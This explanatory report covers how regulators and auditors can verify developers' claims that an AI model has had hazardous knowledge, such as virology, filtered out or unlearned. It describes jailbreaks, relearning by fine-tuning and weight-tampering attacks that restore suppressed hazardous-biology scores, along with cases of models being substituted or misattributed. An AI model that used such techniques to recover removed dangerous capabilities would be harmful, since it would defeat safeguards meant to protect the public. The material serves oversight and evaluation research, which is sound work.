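# Legal powers to compel developer access for verifying AI capability-removal claims

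## What a capability-removal claim says and what checking it requires

A capability-removal claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks a hazardous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data or erased the knowledge afterwards. If the statement is true, the model needs fewer safeguards than one that has the knowledge but is trained to refuse to share it. But the developer holds almost all the evidence, and regulators, government testing institutes, auditors and courts vary widely in how much of it they can demand.

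Developers have disclosed little of that evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reported that several large companies had begun to mention filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

### Training, filtering, unlearning and refusal

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a passage. Training software compares each prediction with the text that follows and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. The weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further.

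The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, divides AI model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the text. In pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, the model learns its general knowledge. Post-training refines this base model for use. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. At release, the developer either publishes the weights for download or keeps them and sells API access, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs through the developer's interface.

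Data filtering happens before pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues checked every document against a list of suspect terms. They passed those containing two or more terms to a classifier, a small program that scored the content, and removed those that scored above a threshold. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, write on their Alignment Science Blog that they scored every document for harmfulness, deleted those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, and found that this did less damage to the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. "We filtered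 the data" can therefore describe quite different operations, and an outsider needs the word list, the threshold and the unit of removal to understand what a developer did.

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed a method that alters the model's internal activity when the input is hazardous text and keeps it close to the original when the input is harmless. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "unlearning" for cases in which the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without a precisely specified set of documents. They class most safety work now called unlearning as suppression, editing or refusal. A developer that announces unlearning in this looser sense is claiming only that the model no longer produces certain answers, not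 that the influence of the data is gone.

Refusal training is a weaker measure still, because it leaves the knowledge in the weights. During post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford describe such training as easy to bypass, either with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat it) or with a little further training. Filters that block dangerous questions and answers are separate from the weights. A developer that has used only refusal training and filters cannot truthfully claim to have removed a capability, although to a user typing in questions its model may look much like one that never learned the material.

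### The virology case and its four parts

This report uses a hypothetical example throughout. A developer launches a model through an API and announces that it filtered virology protocols from the training data, and that the model scores near chance (25%, since each question has four options) on a hazardous-biology test. The closest real test is WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues published as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

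The announcement makes two assertions outright and leaves its readers to assume two more.

| Part | What the developer asserts or implies | Evidence that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Process claim | We ran the filter as described, on everything the model learned from | The training corpus, the filter code and the records of the training run |
| Absence claim | The model, as it stands, lacks the ability | Test scores, with refusals accounted for |
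| Durability claim | Further training will not cheaply bring the ability back | Retraining trials |
| Identity claim | The model we tested is the model you are using | A fingerprint of the deployed weights, matched against the tested copy |

Filter code and a stored corpus don't establish the process claim, even though it looks like the easiest to document. The developer may not have run the filter, and may have trained the model on a different corpus. Because a developer can falsify the data it reports, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that it hand over a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. A verifier can then repeat a few stretches of training and see whether the weights come out nearly the same. These checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation.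 They also concede that a check that uses a practical amount of computation will almost certainly miss a false account that differs from the truth in only a few data points. That limit is tolerable for most purposes, but it is a problem for virology protocols, where the dispute may be about a small number of documents.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that writes a signed record of each training step. A verifier can use this record to check whether a given document was in the training data or, as matters here, was left out. In tests on models of up to about 2 billion parameters (the individual weights), training took at most 1.19 times as long with the software running. The software protects against a false claim that a document was withheld only if the verifier has the training data as well as the model. It makes the record during training, so a developer that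 did not use it then cannot produce one afterwards.

The developer has offered a test score as evidence that the capability is absent, which is at least the right kind of evidence. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the model scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the WMDP benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They do not accept that a high score shows a model could help, since it may hold the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

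A model can score low for reasons other than lacking knowledge, and a model that lacks the knowledge can still score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A general-purpose model that has no virology knowledge but can use cues in the answer options should beat 25% on the full set, so a score of exactly chance there would also need explaining.

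One explanation is refusal. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and the model declines 60 and gets 10 of the remaining 40 right, as a guesser would. Its score is 10% if refusals count as wrong answers, 25% if the tester drops the refused questions, and 70% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes this as a decision about which error to prefer, overstating an ability or missing it. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI as saying that the method yields "a conservative upper bound on performance". The developer in the virology case has published one figure without saying how it counted refusals, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

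The scope of a removal claim also depends on what "the model" includes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology poorly from memory but well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A product that can search the web will find such passages. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats untested components as outside any removal claim. On that view, a score for the model alone does not support a claim about the product with its search tool.

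Testing the durability claim requires training the model further on virology text and checking whether the ability returns. In published experiments, it has returned far sooner after unlearning than after filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sensibly measures durability as the amount of compute needed to recover the lost ability. The developer needs to define "cheaply" with a specific compute budget, because an evaluator cannot refute the claim without one.

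The remaining check is identity, meaning whether the model that was tested is the one serving customers. The plainest evidence is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file of weights, which changes if any weight changes. An inspector computes the fingerprint of the tested copy and of the copy on the servers that answer customers, then compares the two. A customer with API access can examine only the outputs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy did no better than chance. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence, but several providers do not disclose them. The paper suggests relying instead on secure hardware that can attest to the software it is running.

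The model users get is sometimes not the one that was advertised or tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports a reseller that advertised GPT-5 but whose responses matched those of a low-cost open model. Those cases concern intermediaries, who have their own reasons to cut costs. Developers have also been unclear about which model a result describes. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it quoted a leaderboard score earned by an "experimental chat version", a phrase recorded in Willison's *Llama 4*. The German technology site Heise reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Meta had labeled the entry as experimental but had not pointed out that the score came from a different model than the freely available one.

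The same question can arise even when testing is careful and honest. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio describes testing a "representative launch candidate" and a "railfree" variant, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. This is a good way to look for an ability, but someone still has to show that the candidate and the launched product have the same weights.

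Proving one of the four parts does not prove the others. The developer in the virology case may have run its filter exactly as described and still have a capable model, because protocols survived in fragments or in languages the word list did not cover. Rathi and Radford cite a harmless precedent in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that picked up basic French from English training documents containing only scraps of French. Alternatively, the developer may have skipped the filter and used unlearning to suppress the knowledge after the model was finished. The process claim would then be false, the absence claim might be true, and the durability claim would probably be false. A model can also pass every laboratory test while the developer sells, under the same name, a later version with extra training on a biotechnology client's documents. The identity claim can be exactly true of a model that answers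 virology questions fluently. Only durability depends on another part, absence, because a model that never lacked the ability has nothing to restore.

### How an outsider obtains the evidence

An outsider can get this evidence through legal compulsion, by agreement with the developer, from documents that the law requires developers to publish, or from the weights if the developer releases them.

A voluntary agreement can provide extensive access, as the SecureBio arrangement did, but only while the developer is willing. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, no access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Mandatory publication does not depend on the developer's willingness, but it provides only the developer's own account and gives readers no way to check it against the underlying evidence. In the virology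 case, it would put the process claim in writing, which would be useful if a regulator later obtained the records.

If a developer releases the weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test and attempt the retraining without a legal order or permission. The weights do not include the training corpus, so the process claim still rests on the developer's word unless the developer also publishes the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A downloaded copy also does not show what the developer runs on its own servers.

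Compulsion here requires a legal basis for the demand, a deadline, and a penalty for refusal. Without a legal basis, a developer may lawfully refuse; without a deadline, it can delay indefinitely; and without a penalty, it risks only its reputation by refusing. The text of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, includes all three. Under *Article 92*, a request for access to a model must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. *Article 91* sets similar terms for requests for documents and information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding either documents or access.

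When such a power takes effect matters as much as its wording. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that until August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could only engage with developers informally. From that date, the Commission could require the virology developer to answer a question that the Office could have asked only informally in July.

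Different legal demands produce different evidence. An order for documents would produce the filter code and the developer's own test results. An order for API access would let an evaluator rerun the biology test, with a stated rule for refusals. The evaluator needs the weights for the retraining trial, or at least a way to train the model further through the developer's systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists weights among the things an access decision may cover. Someone the evaluator trusts must compute the fingerprint on the machines that serve the customers.

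## How removed abilities return under further training

Further training can bring back an ability that a developer has removed. How quickly it returns depends largely on whether the model ever had the knowledge. A model whose training data was filtered to remove virology has to learn the subject from scratch. If the model instead learned virology and then underwent unlearning, further training may only need to reverse a small change that stopped it from using what it had already learned.

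### Why unlearning can leave knowledge in the weights

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues developed alongside the WMDP benchmark. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU picks one layer of a finished model and fine-tunes the model toward two goals. On hazardous text, that layer's activations should move toward a large random vector. On harmless text, they should stay where they were in the original model. The training software minimizes a combined error:

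L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget is the average squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and the random vector. L_retain is the average squared distance between the new and original activations on harmless text, and α is the weight on L_retain.

After this training, the later layers receive noise whenever the subject is hazardous, and the model's answers become incoherent. But the change is small. Li and colleagues altered the weights in only three layers and tried runs of 150 to 500 updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained their models for about 119,000 updates. The layers after the chosen one keep their original weights, so anything they stored about viruses is probably still there, and further training only has to restore a usable signal.

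O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study by Jain and others, which similarly concluded that fine-tuning in general usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Some methods presented as unlearning do not change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a family of these methods that act only while the model is running, for example by corrupting the input or editing activations, and may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

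### How a recovery test works

A tester measures the model's score on a fixed set of questions, trains the model on relevant text, and measures the score again. The tester sets the training budget in advance, usually as a number of steps (updates to the weights) or tokens. The tester also gives the same training to a comparison model that never had the knowledge.

The result means little without that comparison. Suppose the model in the virology case scores 26% before retraining and 55% afterwards. If a model that never saw virology also climbs to 55%, the retraining text taught both models the subject. If the comparison model reaches only 30%, most of the gain came from knowledge already in the weights. Both outcomes show that the ability is easy to restore, which counts against the durability claim, but only the second shows that the developer had hidden the knowledge rather than removed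 it.

A comparison model is expensive because someone has to train it from scratch on different data. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pre-training under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models were far smaller than those leading developers sell. Testers of commercial models will usually need a cheaper substitute.

### WMDP, RMU and the first recovery results

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to help researchers develop unlearning methods. Specialists wrote questions close to dangerous material without including it, at a cost of more than $200,000. The conference version has 3,668 questions, somewhat fewer than the first release. The researchers also kept 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions were a fair proxy. One model's scores on the two sets were similar to each other both before and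 after unlearning.

Researchers applied RMU to three openly available models and tested their general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Guessing scores 25% on all of these tests.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | Hazardous cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
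| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The overall general-knowledge scores conceal some damage. RMU also sharply lowered scores on the introductory virology questions in MMLU, which are harmless.

Two further checks seemed to show that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's activations, but they did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that would break the model's defenses. The search got an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The researchers concluded that RMU did more than mask the information.

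In an appendix, Li and colleagues report unlearning cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B and then fine-tuning the model on the same cybersecurity text they had used for the unlearning. Its score on the hazardous questions recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their work because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it deploys a model. That defense is reasonable for an API product, but it offers no protection if someone steals the weights.

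The experiment also did not establish what caused the recovery. The retraining text covered the subject of the test, so the model might have recovered hidden knowledge or learned the material again.

### Separating hidden knowledge from new learning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish facts a model kept from facts it learns during retraining. They choose facts that the model is supposed to have lost, where knowing some does not help in guessing the others. They split the facts at random, retrain the model on one part, and test it only on the rest. Since the retraining text contains nothing about the test questions, a model that answers them correctly must have had the facts all along.

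"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" defines removal strictly. For example, an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights must be zero. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so the paper estimates it by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing its accuracy on the rest.

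Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The test material included the dates of twentieth-century events, general examination questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. For each set, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157. They compared RMU with two simpler methods, one that trains the model to make the target text less likely and another that trains it on wrong answers. They considered only versions that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

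Their measure, the recovery rate, is the retrained model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by that of the original model given the same retraining. For knowledge acquired in pre-training, it was at least 88% for every method. The rate can overstate how much knowledge returns, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model gets 60% right, a model with no knowledge would still get 25%, for a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 53%, so the retrained model would still have most of the knowledge, with roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

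Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining restored much of its accuracy on the "forgotten" dates. They also retrained the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

As a control, the researchers assigned random birthdays to random names, pairings no model could know. Llama 3 scored at most 31.2% on held-out birthdays after retraining on the others, so the retraining itself taught it very little about the test questions. The researchers then taught the model all the birthdays by fine-tuning and applied each unlearning method. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the two simpler methods. Facts added late seem easier to remove than those learned in pre-training, so a method could look more durable than it is if a regulator tests it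 by planting harmless made-up facts in a model, having the developer unlearn them, and seeing if they return.

The test cannot certify that information is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that cannot be divided into independent pieces. The same is probably true of troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, which is closer to what people fear from a virology model than knowledge of isolated facts is.

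### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues asked whether filtering lasts longer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The models differed only in what the filter had removed.

The word list contained 6,178 terms that another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. In a test on labeled documents, it caught about 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The "strong" filter used only the word list in both phases and removed 9.36% of the documents in the second phase. The "weak" filter also used only the word list in the first phase, but added the classifier in the second and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Even when the researchers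 used the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

They tested the models on their reduced set of 868 WMDP biology questions and on 1,076 questions in cloze format. In that format, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing the options together.

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
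|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

The filtered models scored at or near chance in the cloze format but still about ten points above chance on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. A developer that quoted only the cloze score could make a much stronger claim of removal than one that quoted only the multiple-choice score.

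For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Before any retraining, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple choice. Those scores alone would have given no reason to prefer either method.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained all the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, going through the collection twice. The retraining used 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models' scores rose but remained well below the unfiltered model's. The researchers report that filtering resisted retraining more than ten times as well as existing post-training safeguards, which earlier work had usually undone within a few hundred steps.

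The test was demanding for the filtered models because the retraining papers included the ones the specialists had used to write the questions. But the filter's word list came from the same collection of papers, so the filter should do well on questions drawn from them. The experiment cannot show how much hazardous material of other kinds the filter missed.

The researchers also repeated the retraining with ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The text had nothing to do with hazardous biology, so it could not have taught the model the answers, which must already have been in the weights. Any customer who fine-tuned such a model for an innocent purpose might have made them accessible again by accident.

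Circuit breaking partly made up for filtering's weakness against information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the abstract. Unlike the filtered models, those with circuit breaking answered poorly even when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Combining the two methods gave the best results across the attacks tested one at a time, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. The researchers reasonably note that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may not be adding much.

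The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous-biology tests. They suspect the fake documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and better at exploiting cues in the questions.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of unwanted behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular fact. If they are right, results from filtering virology data are of little use in judging a developer's claim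 to have filtered out a tendency such as willingness to deceive.

### Larger models and newer methods

Rathi and Radford trained a series of models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which let them see how the effects of filtering change with model size. Even the largest was smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' models. Rathi and Radford used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small are too weak to show any dangerous ability.

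Filtering suppressed medical knowledge more effectively in larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the medical performance of a model trained with individual tokens removed, and about one-thirtieth to match one trained with whole documents removed.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with tokens removed from its training data needed 13 times as much text as the model treated with RMU, while the model with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. The RMU model had performed worst before retraining, but most of RMU's effect disappeared almost immediately.

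The figure of 1.5 is much lower than O'Brien and colleagues' factor of more than ten, though both concern the removal of whole documents. Several differences could explain the gap. Medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous biology and may be harder to filter cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed documents against false alarms. One team measured how far a test score rose within a fixed budget, while the other measured how much text the model needed to catch up completely. Rathi and Radford also picked the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, that restored each model fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report using a single rate. Until someone runs both tests on the same models, it would be unwise to quote either number as the general advantage of filtering.

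A further reason for caution is that larger models needed less retraining to recover, relative to their pre-training compute, whichever method the researchers had used. This amount fell more steeply with size for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's relative advantage grew. But leading commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, so a developer that cites this research is extrapolating.

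*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and *RepSelect* (2026) both propose unlearning methods meant to be harder to reverse. An earlier test gives reason to treat such proposals carefully. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method built to resist harmful fine-tuning, and after trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that studies continue to show that current techniques are fragile, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) observes that targeted retraining can often restore unlearned knowledge.

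Much of the field still judges success by scores taken before any retraining. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a method called UUE scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on general knowledge. That is progress toward showing that an ability is absent, but neither score measures whether it stays absent after further training.

### What a recovery result proves

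If an ability returns within a stated amount of further training, the claim that its removal would withstand that much training is false. If it doesn't return, the result shows only that one tester failed with one method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might draw more ability out of their models.

The retraining budget is the easiest part to specify and also the easiest to set too low. The researchers retrained on 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the models saw in training, and acknowledge that this is not a very large amount. They add that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. They think the harder part for an attacker may be assembling good training text, which takes money and expertise. If so, a budget stated only in steps or chip-hours leaves out what may be the main obstacle.

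The choice of questions can change the result even more. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that cut a model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%. On the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the same method lowered the score only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the facts. It also reports a 100-step recovery test, but the multiple-choice score had fallen so little that there was hardly anything to recover. A developer could truthfully report that such a model showed almost no recovery, but this would not be evidence that the hazardous knowledge had been removed.

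The tester's skill also matters, and it is harder to specify in a claim. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best result. A tester who tried only one might have chosen badly and concluded that the knowledge was gone. With two runs of 157 questions each, they estimated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, so a small rise in accuracy after retraining might be noise.

Recovery tests can also provide evidence about the process claim, which otherwise depends on the developer's records. Suppose a tester fine-tunes the virology model on encyclopedia text and its virology score rises well above its starting point. The tester would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the model refusing fewer questions or getting better at multiple choice. If the gain also appeared on a cloze test, the knowledge was probably in the weights from the start, and either the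 filter missed a lot or the developer never ran it. The test needs no hazardous text, which makes it safer than most. A flat score would not prove that the filter ran, since the developer might have used an unlearning method that withstands that kind of training.

To let evaluators test its durability claim, the virology developer would have to state, for example, that the model still scores below 35% on a named set of questions after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of virology papers, at the most effective of six learning rates.

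## Whether API access is enough to test the claim

An evaluator could not run that retraining trial through an ordinary API account, which only lets customers send text and read the replies. Those replies can refute a capability-removal claim if the evaluator gets the model to explain what it supposedly doesn't know. They are much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because a model that never learned virology may give the same answers as one that went through unlearning or one trained to fail the test.

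*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of leading proprietary models had received black-box access and a few documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most evaluators still had only black-box API access in December 2025, although a few government institutes had tried deeper forms.

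### What each level of access can test

| Access | Parts of the claim it can test | What the developer could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Can refute absence, and occasionally process | Knowledge behind refusals, filters or deliberate failure; a change of model |
| Output probabilities | Absence, more precisely; some evidence on identity and process | Suppressed knowledge; individual documents that the filter missed |
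| A version without refusals or filters | Absence, without the most common false explanation for a low score | Suppressed knowledge; differences between this version and the product |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Durability, and absence more thoroughly | Restrictions on the training; which model the servers are training |
| Weights | Absence and durability, by any method; identity, if someone also checks the servers | How the developer trained the model |
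| Training data and code | Process | A different corpus, or a filter that never ran |

Testing through text alone has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the model's internal design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. In the virology case, such access tests the product as customers get it, including the search tool and filters. Text outputs can also refute the process claim. If the model recites a long passage from a virology protocol word for word, the training-data filter almost certainly missed a copy of that document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) counts such extraction among the few sound ways to prove that a model trained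 on a text.

A model's text output is poor evidence of its identity. Checks based on outputs can miss real substitutions, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes, and can also raise false alarms. *CertClaim* (2026) explains that existing tests compare a service with one reference setup, so they can mistake an honest provider's change of settings for a change of model. The substitution that matters most here is a fine-tuned variant of the same model, which Cai and colleagues include in their definition of the problem.

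Output probabilities show the evaluator how strongly the model favors each answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this gives a more accurate estimate than sampling answers. A single reading might show that the model assigns the right option a probability of 0.31, which would otherwise take hundreds of repetitions of the same question to estimate. Cloze tests also depend on these probabilities.

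Probabilities are also evidence about the process claim, because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it trained on. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much an outsider can learn this way. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They then compared the retrained model with the one from the institute's own run, which had not included those documents. Their main measure identified only 3.8% of new documents inserted once, while wrongly flagging 1% of those not inserted. Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

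An evaluator therefore could not tell whether one virology paper had got through the filter, but might detect that a whole collection had. The evaluator would need a set of similar papers that were certainly not in the training data, and a reference model trained in almost the same way. For a closed model, probably only the developer could supply the reference model. Zhang and colleagues explain that without one, nobody knows how often the test would flag a model that had not been trained on the documents.

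If evaluators can test a version without refusals or filters, they no longer have to decide how to score refused questions. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, since the evaluator sees only text. They add that the reasoning a model writes out before answering can help distinguish a refusal from a real inability. But unlearning may have suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it, and a version that skipped refusal training has different weights from the product, so its results may not apply to the product. Results may not apply even when the weights match. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "configuration drift", in which a new tool, a looser filter or a change in which model handles a request alters what the deployed system can do.

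Fine-tuning through the interface is the lowest level of access that can test whether the removal is durable. The evaluator uploads the training text, and the developer's servers update the model. If the developer blocks virology text, the evaluator cannot run the most relevant trial. The developer could also limit the number of steps or the learning rate, or update only a small add-on to the model.

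An evaluator with the weights can choose every detail of the retraining and can read or alter the model's activations. Casper and colleagues expected interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to help establish that a model lacks particular knowledge. However, retraining recovered knowledge that probes had missed in the RMU results, which is a reason for caution. Even with the weights, the fingerprint check requires access to the servers, and the European Commission's list of possible access types includes the hosting infrastructure.

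None of this access shows how the developer built its training set. Charnock and colleagues describe three increasing degrees of disclosure: a list of excluded topics, estimates of how much dual-use material got past the filters, and controlled searches of the data. In the virology case, a search would be the most useful of the three, because the evaluator could look for protocols under names missing from the developer's word list.

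### The argument that outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues made the general case in 2024, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, supplied much of the experimental support. Applied to capability removal, the argument runs as follows:

1. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.
2. The worst behavior found therefore sets a lower limit on what the model can do, not an upper one.
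3. A claim that an ability is absent asserts an upper limit.
4. Changing a model's weights or activations can reveal abilities that inputs miss, and ordinary API access does not allow this.
5. API access can therefore refute a removal claim but cannot adequately support one.

Testers cannot try every possible input. Che and colleagues observe that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Testing therefore gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, except that a large random sample of questions does support an upper limit on how well it will answer similar questions put in the same way. That upper limit does not apply when someone searches for an unusual prompt that works.

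Che and colleagues ran an experiment to test the claim that tampering reveals more. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove Llama 3 8B Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried 11 attacks on the models. Five searched for inputs that would bring the knowledge back, and six altered the model's activations or weights. Each attack had to work across many questions, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer.

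The table gives each method's best checkpoint score, for four of the methods, on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing earns 25%. The last column gives scores out of 10 on a test of conversation quality.

| Model | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
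| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting shows the problem most clearly. An evaluator who tried all five input attacks would have seen a score of 28% and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised the score to 66%. An API customer could have run at most three of those attacks, because the other two used the model's gradients, which are calculated from its weights. The only method that withstood most of the tampering produced a model with poor fluency.

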